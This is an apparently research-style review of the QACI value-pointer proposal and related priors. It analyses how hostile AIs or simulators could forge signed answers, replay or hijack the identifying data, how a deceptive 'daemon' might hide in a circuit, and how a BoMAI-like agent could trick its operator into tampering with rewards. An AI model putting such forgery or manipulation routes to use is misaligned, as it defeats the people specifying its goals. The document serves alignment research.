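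QACI's blobs are far longer than this because they also have to hold questions and answers. The signature that marks an answer as genuine takes 2^31 bits, about 268 megabytes, and the question blob has to be as long as the signed answer. The extra length also helps because nobody knows L. For example, QACI's weighting of time lowers a world-state's weight with the square of the number of steps before it. After 10^120 steps, that is a factor of 10^240, or about 800 bits in the plain universal prior. A one-gigabyte blob has eight billion bits, which would be enough even if L were ten million times the 600 bits in the example.

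### Who still gets the string

The anchor works best against the guesser. In the previous section's worst case, the counterfeit was 340 bits ahead of the intended hypothesis. If the designers add a 1,000-bit anchor that the guesser can't predict, its weight falls by a factor of 2^1000, which puts it 660 bits behind. The intended hypothesis incurs no extra penalty, since it reads the string from the same disk as the rest of the data.

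An outside simulator doesn't need to encode the string either, because it runs our world and reads the string from the place where the simulated computer wrote it. If the counterfeit in the example were a simulator, it would stay 340 bits ahead however long the anchor was.

A latecomer can copy the blob. Keeping it secret would not prevent this, because the formula contains the blob and the AI has to receive the formula. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* lists future hostile intelligences among the ways the design could fail, and proposes favouring locations causally upstream of the AI.

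A replica builder that doesn't know the string has to run copies of Earth until the right data appear by chance. For a 1,000-bit anchor, this would take about 2^1000, or 10^301, attempts, which is more than can fit in a universe with room for 10^120 events. A builder that knows the string can write it onto the computer in every replica, but it must first get the string by simulating our world or finding it in an archive.

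### Strings from quantum measurements

In the cases so far, the laws of physics and the starting conditions determine the string. This may change if the string comes from quantum measurements, which are a natural source of good random numbers. On the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch. A short program can compute all the branches together, but a hypothesis then has to specify one of them. After n measurements with fifty-fifty outcomes there are 2^n equally weighted branches, so specifying the right one takes n bits. Leake and Persson's formula weights world-states by squared amplitude instead of writing the choice of branch into a program, and this reduces the weight by the same factor of 2^n. They hope that our world-state's weight is not exponentially small, but a quantum anchor deliberately makes it so.

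This does not affect the contest with an outside simulator, because the simulated Earth has the same branches as the real one, and picking the right branch takes n bits in either.

The guesser, however, gains a great deal. It can make n quantum measurements of its own, and in one branch out of 2^n the results will match our string. Specifying that branch takes n bits, and the intended hypothesis also needs n bits to specify ours, so the anchor cancels out. The guesser doesn't even have to choose a target, because its branches cover every possible string. If the anchor were the only identifying data, the intended hypothesis in the example would take 600 + n bits and the counterfeit, with no target to specify, would take 160 + n. The counterfeit would be 440 bits shorter however long the anchor was. Plain noise in an easily described place benefits in the same way, although its answers would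 be garbage.

Leake lists as an open question whether many-worlds lets hostile alien superintelligences forge any blob we could put together. If the prior penalizes branches, it seems they can, and the penalty per bit is the same for their forging the blob as for our having it.

It may not be possible to avoid quantum sources, because the thermal noise in ordinary electronics probably has a quantum origin. Avoiding them would also cause a problem elsewhere in QACI. When the question blob comes from quantum measurements, replacing it means moving to a branch that shares our past up to the measurements but where they came out differently. In a strictly deterministic universe, no history leads to the altered disk, so P is zero and the location gets no weight. QACI therefore needs a question that could have come out differently, but if the prior penalizes specifying which outcome occurred, the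 question's random bits don't help to identify the world.

What separates the real world from a forgery is data that the forger finds expensive and our world makes likely. For any data, the intended hypothesis gains

(bits the forger needs for the data) − (bits our world needs for the data, including choices of branch).

For quantum coin flips the difference is zero. For other kinds of data it may be large.

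### Text dumps and the AI's code

In QACI, Leake and Persson supplement the question blob with two "observation" blobs. The designers make the first before the question blob and the second after it, but before they launch the AI. Each would probably contain a full explanation of the plan, the AI's code, a dump of Wikipedia and other large parts of the internet, and a copy of a language model. The second would be mostly the first with newer content. The formula looks for the question in the future of the first observation. It also requires the second observation to be more in the question's future than the question is in the second observation's future. Leake calls this last condition "a bit hacky".

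By the measure above, a large text dump such as Wikipedia should do much better than coin flips, because thousands of articles depend on the same coastlines, wars and chemical elements. A forger who relies on lucky quantum measurements has to get every bit of the text by luck. A cleverer forger would compress the text, and would then have to specify the compressor and whatever it can't predict. In our world, the text requires only the choices of branch that made it come out as it did. Nobody knows how many fewer bits that takes. If people's choice of words often depends on quantum noise in their brains or surroundings, then a good part of Wikipedia is no better than coin flips for this purpose.

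The AI's code identifies the AI equally well in every simulation that runs the same AI. The code mainly helps the AI work out where and how it is running.

Leake also considers replacing the file with an observation that a program fetches from the internet in parts, as the AI reads them. To the AI, the whole observation would look like a fixed mathematical object. The AI could then observe much more of the world than anyone could download beforehand, which Leake tentatively hopes might help against aliens who use many-worlds to forge blobs. But giving an AI this kind of internet access is a security risk, and the dialogue concludes that the idea is probably unviable.

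All these data identify a world and a date much better than they identify a person. An encyclopedia hardly limits what a particular user would answer, unless that user wrote a lot of it, and a random string doesn't limit the answer at all. This isn't a problem if the location is right, because the physics of the located world then supplies the whole person, including everything that nobody measured. But the string fits just as well if somebody else is at the keyboard.

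### Brain scans as an anchor

The data in Christiano's design limit the person's behaviour, since a program that reproduces the scans must reproduce at least part of how that brain responded. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that every mathematical model of a brain is approximate, citing the statistician George Box's warning that all models are wrong but some are useful. This objection matters if the shortest program that fits the data is a crude model of the brain. But the intended hypothesis could instead contain our world, including the actual brain, in which case nothing about the person would be approximate.

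More scans help with crude models, though less than their size suggests. A scan contains a lot of random noise from the instrument, and if the noise is quantum in origin, every hypothesis needs the same number of bits to encode it. The crude model falls behind only on structure that can be predicted from the real brain but not from the model. If the model needs one extra bit per scan to encode that structure, a thousand scans put it a thousand bits further behind.

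More scans may not determine the outcome of the long reflection, because scans record hours of ordinary mental activity, and two programs can both match all of that activity but predict different final conclusions for the person.

Designers could store a random string and a set of brain scans on the same disk. A location would then have to contain both the string and records of the right person's brain, which would count against many locations where the wrong person answers. This wouldn't stop an attacker who has a faithful copy of the person and controls the copy's surroundings.

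### What an anchor costs, and how to check one

Generating a long random file is easy, but it is harder to make sure that the person sees any change to it and responds correctly. A computer often holds the same file in several places, such as the disk, the working memory and the screen. If g changes only the copy on the disk, the person might see the old string and never learn that there was a question. Operators can reduce this risk by making everything the person sees depend on the one copy that serves as the blob. In Leake's plan, somebody reads the blob right after the computer generates it and writes an answer only if it doesn't look random. In the real world it does look random, so the person has to understand the scheme well enough to do the right thing in a situation that never arises. Leake suggests giving them about a week for each answer.

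A reviewer can check an anchor's length more rigorously than most claims about description length, because one-sided estimates are enough. The reviewer needs only an upper bound on L, which any explicit program that finds the blob provides, and a lower bound on the anchor's description length, which comes from counting. There are fewer than 2^(n−s) programs shorter than n − s bits, so fewer than one in 2^s of all n-bit strings have a description that short. A uniformly random 1,000-bit string has less than a one-in-a-million chance of having a description under 980 bits.

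Nobody can write out a complete program for our physics, so the reviewer has to use a generous estimate of L. Even with a megabyte allowed for physics, coordinates and decoding, a one-gigabyte blob would be a thousand times longer than it needs to be.

A large file can still have a short description. Suppose the gigabyte comes from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short seed into a long string that looks random. With a 256-bit seed, the whole file can be described in 256 bits plus the length of the generator. If the generator takes fewer than 344 bits, this description is shorter than L in the example, and the anchor fails. Compression software wouldn't reveal this, because a file it can't compress may still have a short description. The reviewer therefore has to inspect the source of the bits.

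The reviewer also has to check how the prior treats quantum branches. If the prior adds one bit for the outcome of each fair measurement, those bits appear on both sides of the comparison and don't count toward n, so a gigabyte of pure quantum noise is an anchor of length zero.

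## Signing the answer and taking the earliest match

A random anchor, however long, does not stop an attacker who has a copy of it. QACI has two measures against such attackers. First, the answer must carry a signature, a string meant to show that the answer came from the intended process. Second, when a locating program finds signed answers at several future moments, the formula should keep the earliest one.

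### Why an answer needs a signature

One reader of Leake and Persson's post called the signing "a very unorthodox choice" and couldn't see why it was there. The reason is a difference between questions and answers. The formula contains the question blob, so a program that locates the question has to find that exact string. Nobody can write the answer into the formula beforehand, so the formula has to cover every possible answer and measure how easy each one is to find.

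Suppose answers were only eight bits long. Any eight bits in the world would be one of the 256 possible answers, so a program could read a blank stretch of disk and return 00000000. It could also contain an answer, disguised by the bit-flipping trick from the previous section, which would take about eight extra bits. Real answers are much longer, but "score this action 1 and all others 0" is short in a formal language, so a locating program can contain that expression without reading anything a person wrote.

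QACI's remedy uses a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a fixed-length string that looks random. The same input always gives the same output, but changing one bit of the input changes about half of the output. With a good hash, nobody can work back from the output to the input, or find two inputs with the same output. In QACI a signed answer is

Sign(answer, question) = ExpensiveHash(answer followed by question), followed by the answer,

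and the formula searches only for strings of this form. A stretch of memory has almost no chance of containing a correct signature by accident, and the signature for one question doesn't fit another.

Most digital signatures use a private key that only the signer knows, and anyone can check the result with a public key. That would fail here because a locating program takes the whole world-state as its input, including the private key on the signer's computer, so it could use the key to sign any answer. QACI's signature contains no secret. It shows that somebody did a computation that takes a lot of computing power, but it doesn't identify who did it.

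### How expensive the hash has to be

Leake and Persson require that the hash take longer to compute than a correct locating program has time to run. If a locating program can compute the hash, the signature gives no protection, because the program can take arbitrary bits and sign them itself. Description length doesn't prevent this. Although a signature looks random, the answer, the question and the hash function together fully describe it, and a program may be able to read all three from the designers' own disks. Only running time penalizes the forgery, since the weight of a pair of locating programs falls in proportion to the number of steps they take.

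Leake and Persson don't estimate how many steps an honest locating program needs. Suppose the program takes one step for every atom on Earth, about 10^50, because it has to separate a blob from the rest of the world-state, and that the designers can run a hash that takes 10^25 steps. A forger that computes the hash then takes 10^50 + 10^25 steps, so the hash adds practically no penalty. If honest location took only 10^10 steps, the same hash would reduce the forger's weight by a factor of 10^15, or about 50 bits.

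The hash therefore has to be enormously harder to compute for a locating program than for the designers. Leake and Persson suggest a hash that requires a quantum computer. This would work because locating programs run on an ordinary deterministic machine. Factoring shows how large the gap might be. By standard estimates, factoring a 15,360-bit number takes around 2^256 steps, or 10^77, with the best known ordinary methods, while a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly. A hash that required factoring such a number would penalize the forger in the first example by a factor of 10^27. That is about 90 bits in the plain universal prior, or 45 in QACI's formula, where each bit counts double.

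The penalty also has an upper limit, because the formula sums over all programs, including some that contain a correct intermediate result that nobody ever computed. If the slow part of the hash produces 256 bits, which a fast generator then stretches to the full length, a program can contain those 256 bits and skip the slow part. The slow part should therefore produce a long output itself.

The AI must also have no way to compute the hash, even with tricks that only a superintelligence would find, but people outside the AI must be able to compute it with little computation. Leake and Persson don't say why, but the AI's memory is part of the world that the formula searches. An AI that computed signatures while weighing possible answers would leave correctly signed answers in its own memory that no person had given. They also want the hash to resist collisions, because if two answers had the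 same hash, an attacker could reuse the person's signature for one answer on the other.

Leake lists the computationally intensive hash among the parts that need more work. One suggested replacement is a formal requirement that the locating programs be "consequentialist agents trying to locate the blob in the way we want". But this requirement would need a mathematical definition of an agent with the right intentions, and QACI uses bitstrings largely to avoid such definitions.

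### The closest match in time

The signature does little to stop a later AI from forging answers. Leake expects the AI's single action to be building and launching a better AI. The designers can restrict the first AI to ordinary computers, but its successor, or an AI that somebody else launches, could build a quantum computer and fill its entire future with signed answers.

The formula gives less weight to later world-states. After n further steps of computation, the weight is proportional to 1/(n + 1)². Halving the weight at every step would also give a finite total, but the present comes after a great many steps, so its weight would be exponentially small, and Leake thinks exponentially unlikely things should count as not existing. The exponent 2 is a natural choice among several that would work.

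This discount is too weak by itself. Suppose one step is an hour and the weight is 1/n², counted from the moment the formula replaces the question. The person signs an answer a week later, at hour 168. At hour 1,680 an AI deletes that answer and writes false ones in other places, where they stay forever. Each is as easy to describe as the original. If the formula added up all matches, the person's answer would get the combined weight of the hours from 168 to 1,680, about 1/168 − 1/1,680 = 0.0054. Each false answer would get about 1/1,680 = 0.0006, so ten of them together would outweigh the person's answer.

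Under the closest-match rule, each locating program counts only its heaviest match. The person's answer gets a weight of 1/168², and each false answer gets 1/1,680², a hundredth as much.

| Places with a false answer | Adding up all matches | Closest match for each program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | attacker ahead, 1.1 to 1 | person ahead, 10 to 1 |
| 100 | attacker ahead, 11 to 1 | even |
| 1,000 | attacker ahead, 111 to 1 | attacker ahead, 10 to 1 |

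In general, an attacker who starts r times as late as the person answers needs more than r − 1 places if the formula adds everything up, and more than r² if it takes closest matches. That is an improvement, but an attacker with a galaxy to fill can probably find r² places. Even when the person has the 10-to-1 lead shown in the table, if the formula averages the scorings, the attacker's favourite action still wins whenever the person rates it within a tenth of the best one.

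The false answers survive because the rule applies to each locating program separately. A program that searches the Moon finds nothing until the attacker arrives, so the attacker's answer is its earliest match. Taking a single earliest match over all programs would eliminate every late answer, but the result would then depend entirely on whichever program reported a match first. When all programs are included, some program always "finds" a signed answer at the first step.

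The published formula may not implement the rule. For each pair of locating programs, it should compare all the world-states in which they find the answer and keep the heaviest. As written, it seems to make a separate comparison for each value of τ, the record of everything in the world-state except the blob. World-states from different times almost always differ in τ, so each is compared only with itself and none is discarded. Making one comparison across all values of τ would fix this.

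Many-worlds physics would still be a problem after that repair. The weight of any exact world-state shrinks as the universe branches, and a week of branching everywhere presumably halves it far more times than there are bits in the signed answer. In some branch, random noise writes a correctly signed answer to the disk just after the question is asked. That branch is extremely unlikely, but it comes before nearly all of the week's branching, so it could easily be the heaviest exact match, and the formula would then return noise. Comparing the total weight of all matching branches at each step, instead of single world-states, should avoid this.

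### Putting the question before the AI

QACI consults a person as they were before the AI's launch, so nothing the AI does can affect them. Leake rejects the simpler design of having the AI ask a living person what to do and try to satisfy the answer, because the AI could take control of the person or the interface and get whatever answer made its job easiest. Leake took the idea of consulting the person's past self from PreDCA, Vanessa Kosoy's proposal that an AI find the agent who caused it to exist, check that this is the right kind of agent, and assist that agent. The opening question is fixed and later ones come from the person's own answers, so the AI can't write a question that manipulates the person.

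Leake argues that this need not freeze the person's values at one date, because a reasonable person would ask for a process in which everyone can keep reflecting and changing their minds. The fixed part would be the commitment to that process, which most people wouldn't want an AI to be able to change arbitrarily.

The formula enforces the order by placing the question between the two observation blobs, both of which predate the launch. It places no such condition on the answer, which exists only in the altered history. Somebody in that history could launch a hostile superintelligence before the person finishes, which Leake lists as an open problem.

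Here the closest-match rule helps the attacker. If a hostile AI signs an answer on day three and the person signs one on day seven, the AI's answer gets (7/3)², or about 5, times the weight if both are equally easy to locate. Shorter intervals would reduce this risk, because all the intervals in a chain begin at the same moment. If the person took only a day for each answer, a hostile AI that appeared on day three would be too late.

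### Replayed and simulated sequences

An attacker can also copy the whole sequence. It writes the first observation, then the question, then the second observation, and sets up a machine that signs the attacker's answer to any question put in place of the copied one. Everything in this replay happens in the right order. The formula's time discount reduces the weight of a replay a thousand years from now by only about one part in seven million, because it counts the steps to the first observation from the beginning of the universe, 13.8 billion years ago. The closest-match rule doesn't eliminate the replay if a different locating program picks out its location.

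The replay can even gain weight. The formula discounts the question and the second observation by their distance in time from the first observation. Suppose the designers produce the question one day after the first observation and the second observation a day later, while the attacker's replay has gaps of one second. The question and the second observation then each get 86,400² times as much weight in the replay, a combined factor of about 5.6 × 10^19, or 66 bits in the plain universal prior. Designers can easily remove most of this advantage by producing the three strings within seconds of one another.

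An outside simulator can produce a correct signature after the correct delay without forging either, because the simulated person sees the changed question, thinks for a simulated week and computes the hash on a simulated quantum computer. The attacker can influence what the person writes, or replace the answer just before the signing. In the earlier example the simulator was 340 bits ahead of the intended hypothesis, and the 90-bit penalty for computing the hash inside a locating program wouldn't reduce that lead, because the program only has to read a string that already exists.

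Signing adds to the computation the simulator must do, and the quantum part might be too much for an attacker with only ordinary computers. But the universal machine in Leake and Persson's formula is quantum, so attackers in many of its universes would have quantum computers too. A slow simulation would also lengthen the gaps between the strings. The question and the second observation would each lose weight with the square of the slowdown, so the total penalty would grow with its fourth power. The attacker can avoid this penalty by recording the strings and writing them out again at its own pace.

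The replica builder's people likewise produce real signatures on real equipment, after a real week.

### What hiding data does to the AI

Withholding information from attackers can also withhold it from the AI. Wei Dai's hashed brain scans, from the discussion of Christiano's pointer, are an example. Hashing the scans leaves the goal mathematically the same, but an AI that can't break the hash can't learn from the definition what the person would object to.

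Christiano's post had already suggested that an AI in difficulty could borrow people's models of one another, or ask. Dai doubted both. The AI would need a usable model of a human before it could borrow human models, and Dai found it implausible that it could form one with the computing power it might start with, even from the original brain data. Dai also wondered what the AI could ask and how anyone could answer, given that nobody knows how to formalise "torture".

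Today's language models can answer questions about what people object to, so Dai's doubt about human models is much weaker now. His example still shows that two definitions of the same goal can differ greatly in how much an AI can learn from them. An AI might know that people hate torture and still have no reason to connect this with a goal whose definition begins with an unbreakable hash.

QACI's signature hides much less than Dai's hash. The observation blobs are in plain text, and they describe the plan and the world the person lives in. The AI can reason about what the person would write and assume that working equipment would sign it. But it can't check a candidate answer by producing the signed version itself.

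Hiding more increases the danger. For instance, a designer could try to stop latecomers from copying the question blob by putting only a hash of it in the formula. If the blob is pure noise, hiding it doesn't deprive the AI of any information about the person, but the hash would have to be at least as long as the blob, or many other strings would match it. The designer would also have to erase the original so thoroughly that no later superintelligence could recover it. Hashing the observation blobs would bring back Dai's problem in full.

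### Whether anyone can guarantee the hash

Nobody has proved that any hash function is as hard to break as its users assume. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, anyone can reverse any hash that is quick to compute. Whether P = NP is still an open question, and even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't show that a particular hash is safe.

QACI's signature needs a function that quantum computers can compute quickly and ordinary computers can't. Nobody has proved that such a function exists. A proof would also show that P and PSPACE are different, which is another open question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but unlimited time. Mathematicians can prove that some functions take a long time to compute, but those functions would be slow for the designers too.

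In practice, people trust a cryptographic problem because many experts have tried to solve it and failed. *New website*, a post on a cryptography blog, describes an attempt, with help from Claude and GPT 6 Astra, to estimate how many human hours have gone into attacking the problems behind public-key encryption. But QACI's hash has to withstand a superintelligence, and we can infer little about what one could do from the total, however large it is.

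Hash functions have also failed after years of use. In 2004 a team led by Xiaoyun Wang found a collision, meaning two inputs with the same output, in MD5, a hash function from the early 1990s. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI found one in SHA-1, which had been a US standard since 1995. QACI's hash also needs to resist collisions.

Cryptographers still trust newer hash functions. SLH-DSA, one of the US post-quantum standards meant to withstand quantum computers, relies entirely on these functions. But that trust doesn't extend to the kind of hash QACI needs. QACI's designers would have to choose a problem that a quantum computer can solve quickly, and the post-quantum standards deliberately avoid such problems.

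### What Leake has changed since 2023

The 2023 formula appears to be the latest complete version of QACI. In an undated comment, Leake mentioned a possible "QACI 2", which would locate the user as whatever is interacting with the computer running the AI, instead of using a beacon such as the question blob.

Leake's later post, *epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, sketches a chatbot that tries to predict what its user would conclude after long reflection. It identifies the user by the conversation so far, without a blob or signature, and marks the end of each simulated answer with a plain line of text. It keeps QACI's preference for the earlier person. The user at the start of the run has the most influence on the result, which Leake says helps prevent hijacking by an AI that could manipulate the user during the conversation. The sketch is much less finished than QACI, and Leake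 calls its mathematics "mostly pseudomath". It also relies mostly on the prior rather than the identifying data, and Leake warns that if hostile hypotheses dominate the prior over users, they could still behave badly while meeting every constraint the user adds.

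## Penalising hypotheses that need much computation

Signatures and anchors don't stop the outside simulator, because its copy of our world contains the anchor and produces the signature. But the simulator's program needs more computation than the intended hypothesis, which only has to run our world. It must run the attacker's universe until a civilisation arises, then the reasoning by which that civilisation picks a target, and then the imitation of the person. The universal prior weights programs only by length, but a speed prior also penalises running time, so designers might hope that it separates the person from the counterfeit.

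Penalising computation only helps if the attacker's program does more computing in total than the intended hypothesis, and it may not. The intended hypothesis runs an entire universe for billions of years to produce the contents of one disk. An attacker can compute only the parts of our world that affect the identifying data, and a guesser doesn't compute our world at all. Attackers in our own universe need almost no more running time than the intended hypothesis.

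### Length plus the logarithm of time

The mildest penalty in common use comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, who added the logarithm of the running time to the length:

Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log₂ t(p, x), over all programs p that output x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to output x. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, turn this measure into a prior by giving each program the weight

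2^(−|p|) / t(p, x).

The name "speed prior" comes from Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*. His motive, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, explains, had nothing to do with attackers. If some machine computes our universe, it presumably has limited resources, so data that take long to compute should be rare. He therefore requires that all the data no program can compute within t steps have a total probability at most proportional to 1/t. One way to define his prior is to run all programs in rounds. In round i, every program of length up to i runs for 2^(i−|p|) steps, and each round counts half as much as the one before. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, this gives each program the weight

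2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x).

Length counts double here, so doubling the running time costs only as much as half a bit of program.

The step counts in this section are illustrative. Suppose an attacker's program takes a million times as many steps as the intended hypothesis. Levin's measure then penalises it by an extra log₂(10^6), or about 20 bits. That would cancel the counterfeit's lead in the earlier example where it was 20 bits ahead. Where it was 340 bits ahead, it would still lead by 320 bits, and it would need to take about 10^102 times as many steps as the intended hypothesis to lose that lead entirely.

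The penalty can also help an attacker. If the intended hypothesis needs 10^120 steps to reach the person, the speed prior penalises it by 399 bits. For a guesser whose simple universe produces its output after 10^60 steps, the penalty is only 199 bits, so the comparison shifts 200 bits in the guesser's favour. A long anchor would easily offset this, but only if the guesser can't predict the anchor.

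A log-time penalty for running a universe is only about 400 bits. A brain has something like 10^14 synapses, so at one bit each, a program that stored the brain's state instead of computing how it came about would be 10^14 bits long. This weakens nostalgebraist's argument that a practical prior would give little weight to programs that run for billions of years. Under a log-time penalty, such a long-running program gets less weight than a quick program only if the quick one is less than about 400 bits longer. If the identifying data include a gigabyte of random bits, a quick program has to contain them, which makes it billions of bits longer.

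Filan and colleagues prove that their prior still predicts well. On a deterministic sequence that some program computes in polynomial time, the number of errors grows at most logarithmically with the sequence's length. They also prove that, as the data grow, programs whose running time grows faster than that of the fastest correct program lose all their influence. This result doesn't rule out an attacker with a fixed overhead, even a trillionfold one, because the ratio of running times doesn't grow. It also applies only as the data keep growing, which a pointer's identifying data don't do.

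Their prior is also computable, but only in doubly exponential time, which is too slow to use in practice. One of the main doubts about attackers was whether they could reason about an uncomputable prior, so designers who switch to a speed prior lose whatever protection uncomputability offered.

### Exponential penalties

A harsher prior multiplies a program's weight by some β below 1 for every step it takes:

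2^(−|p|) × β^t.

Each step then costs log₂(1/β) bits, however many steps came before it. With β = 0.999, about 700 steps cost one bit.

The next table converts running time into the number of extra program bits that would carry the same penalty. It is based on the assumption that simulating a brain takes 10^15 steps per second of thought, or about 3 × 10^22 steps per year. Simulating the brain's physics exactly would take many more.

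| | Length plus log time | Schmidhuber's prior | β = 0.999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year of the person deliberating | 75 | 37 | 4 × 10^19 |
| The same year with a millionfold overhead | 95 | 47 | 4 × 10^25 |
| A universe run of 10^120 steps | 399 | 199 | 10^117 |
| Writing out the brain state instead | 10^14 | 10^14 | 10^14 |

The harsh penalty rules out the attacker's universe, but it also rules out our own universe and the person. The penalty for simulating a year of thought is 4 × 10^19 bits, so a program that stored every brain scan verbatim and then printed an arbitrary answer would easily score better than a faithful simulation.

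A gentler rate could still turn a close contest into one that the intended hypothesis has no hope of winning. If each step adds 10^−22 bits to the penalty, a year of deliberation adds only 3 bits, but a universe run of 10^120 steps adds 10^98. The intended hypothesis therefore can't reach the person by running history from the beginning. It has to contain the brain state, which makes it 10^14 bits long. At this rate, 10^14 bits is also the penalty for 10^36 steps. If any simple universe can produce a civilisation and a good imitation in, say, 10^35 steps, the counterfeit wins by nearly 10^14 bits. Nobody knows how many steps a simple universe needs to produce intelligent life, so we can't rule this out.

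Designers also have to decide when to stop counting computation. A penalty on the answering phase would discourage the long reflection that Christiano's pointer is meant to capture, and a prepared answer would always incur a smaller penalty. Stopping the count when the identifying data are complete exempts long reflection, but it also exempts anything an attacker computes after that point.

### Reasoning about simulators without running them

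Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes an early idea of Christiano's for using a bound on computation against simulation warfare. The predictor should concentrate on the person in the sealed room, because a hypothesis that puts the room on a zoo Earth includes a lot of surroundings that take time to compute. In a later comment on Cohen's 2019 post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Christiano described the hope that the computationally simplest model of a box is a physical model of that box. He considered this plausible but wasn't especially optimistic.

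Taylor doesn't expect the speed prior to achieve this. A hypothesis about zoos doesn't have to simulate the zookeepers' universe. It can estimate abstractly how likely Earth is to be in a zoo and what the zookeepers would do, much as people think about aliens without simulating any. Her example is a program that applies something like a logical inductor to a given physics. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Taylor's program could be both short and fast.

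A commenter on Taylor's post didn't see how this would work. They asked whether the abstract reasoner would still have to simulate the aliens to know what they write. They also asked why an Earth under alien control would get more weight than an ordinary one, unless the idea is that the many possible zoo Earths together outweigh the real one.

The commenter is right that the program has to get the attacker's answer from somewhere, but predicting a choice can take much less computation than simulating the history of whoever makes it. For example, a person can predict that a chess master will take an undefended queen without knowing anything about the master's childhood. When the target is a value pointer, the program doesn't even have to be right about any real aliens, because no observation will ever contradict its answer. And a program that reasons about all the zoos at once can add up their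 weights.

Abstract reasoning can also reduce the computation that the intended hypothesis needs, since a program could work out what the person would conclude without simulating every neuron. The question is then whether the program that reasons well about this person with the least computation would consider simulators at all. A log-time penalty doesn't settle this, because the penalty for taking 10^30 steps is only about 100 bits, whichever conclusion the program reaches.

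### Small circuits

A steep enough penalty on computation rules out even abstract reasoning. Taylor reports Christiano's observation that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. A convolutional network applies the same parameters to every part of its input, and a large enough one can run the Game of Life, so in principle it can contain a universe with attackers. Without weight sharing, every step of computation needs its own parameters, set to the right values, so a long computation needs an equally long description.

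A Boolean circuit, a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates, has the same property if each gate operates once. In 2018 Christiano posed the open question of whether the smallest circuit for a task can contain a "daemon", his word for an agent with goals of its own. There is a simple argument that it can't. An agent only pretending to cooperate uses some gates to decide whether to keep pretending. As long as it cooperates, those gates contribute nothing, so removing them would give a smaller circuit that does the same job.

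This argument may fail because the gates that do the task may not be separable from those that serve the agent's own ends. If the agent does the task well because it plans well, and it uses the same gates to plan for its own ends, there may be nothing to remove. In the *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* discussion, Christiano suggested that a penalty on circuit size might work by making it worthwhile to build in everything that doesn't depend on the particular input, but he still considered the question open.

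A positive answer would help forecasters more than it would help a value pointer. Defining the smallest circuit for a task requires that somebody can check the circuit's outputs on that task. The smallest circuit that fits a pointer's identifying data just prints the data, because it can fit the data without getting the person's answers right.

### A prior that charges for memory

The most developed result about a harsh penalty is in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019). (Michael Cohen, the lead author, later disputed Christiano's account of the universal prior.) The paper's agent, BoMAI, learns to get high rewards. It runs in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in the rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and BoMAI maximises only the current episode's rewards, so power over the outside world should be useless to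 it.

However, BoMAI has to learn what its rewards depend on, and more than one theory fits. One theory is that the reward is the number the operator types. Another is that it is the number a certain memory cell contains a year later, after somebody may have tampered with it. If nobody ever tampers with the cell, both theories make the same predictions, so BoMAI cannot tell from observation which is right. An agent that believed the memory-cell theory would have a reason to trick the operator into tampering with the computer after leaving the room.

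BoMAI's prior is supposed to penalise world-models in which reward depends on how the agent's actions play out in the outside world. Each world-model is a program with two working tapes. Between episodes it can use an unlimited tape, which is large enough to model the entire outside world. During an episode it can work only on a tape of ℓ cells, and its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β < 1. A model that tracks only the room can leave the outside world frozen until the episode ends. If the reward depends on outside events, the model has to track them during the episode, which takes more cells and so lowers its weight.

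The final version therefore penalises memory, not time. An earlier version penalised the number of steps.

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the reward in it doesn't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode have influenced. Their Space Requirements Assumption is that every model which is accurate enough, but not benign, uses more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the true environment. They also assume that the true environment is among the models. The proof then goes roughly as follows:

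1. As data accumulate, BoMAI's leading model becomes as accurate as one likes.
2. If β is small enough, the leading model very probably ends up using no more memory than the true one.
3. By the assumption, a model that is both this accurate and this small must be benign.

As β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes, and the paper has only informal arguments about the period before then.

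The evidence for the assumption is thin, as Cohen and colleagues more or less admit. They looked at ten standard learning environments and, for each, found the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. Network width ranged from 8 units for balancing a pendulum, which has three state variables, to 1,600 for a difficult walking task with 24. But an easier walking task, also with 24 variables, needed only 400. These figures suggest that larger environments take more memory to model, but they provide little evidence about whether a hostile civilisation could find a compact way to imitate a person.

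The proof fails at step 1 for a value pointer because the pointer's answers never become data. A counterfeit can therefore model the person until the question changes and then print a prepared answer, which takes less memory than modelling the person properly.

A memory penalty has one clear advantage over an exponential time penalty, because it doesn't exclude long deliberation. Programs can reuse memory, so a year of thought needs hardly more memory than a day. A pointer's designers could seal the person in a room to answer and penalise only the memory that a hypothesis uses during that time. This would count against a simulator that keeps its civilisation running while the person answers. It would do much less against a simulator that makes all its decisions beforehand and leaves a short instruction.

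### The comment prizes

Cohen had posted the first version online and offered money for criticism. He awarded $365 for eight comments, which are listed in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. Four of them concern what a penalty on computation can do.

Christiano won $90 for finding that the penalty applied to running a model but not to the computation that wrote the model. He supposed that faithful physics takes at least 10^15 steps per episode. With β below 0.999, the penalty then lowers the weight of a model that runs this physics by a factor of at least e^(10^12). A rival program could use the same physics to compute the predictions for the first N episodes in advance and store them in a table. It would need only a few more bits, plus enough to specify N, and would avoid nearly all of the penalty. The penalty therefore wouldn't work as intended until N was too large to specify in about 10^12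 bits. Far fewer bits are enough to specify numbers much larger than any number of episodes that could take place. Cohen conceded the point. In the final version, a table has to fit on the limited tape, so its size counts.

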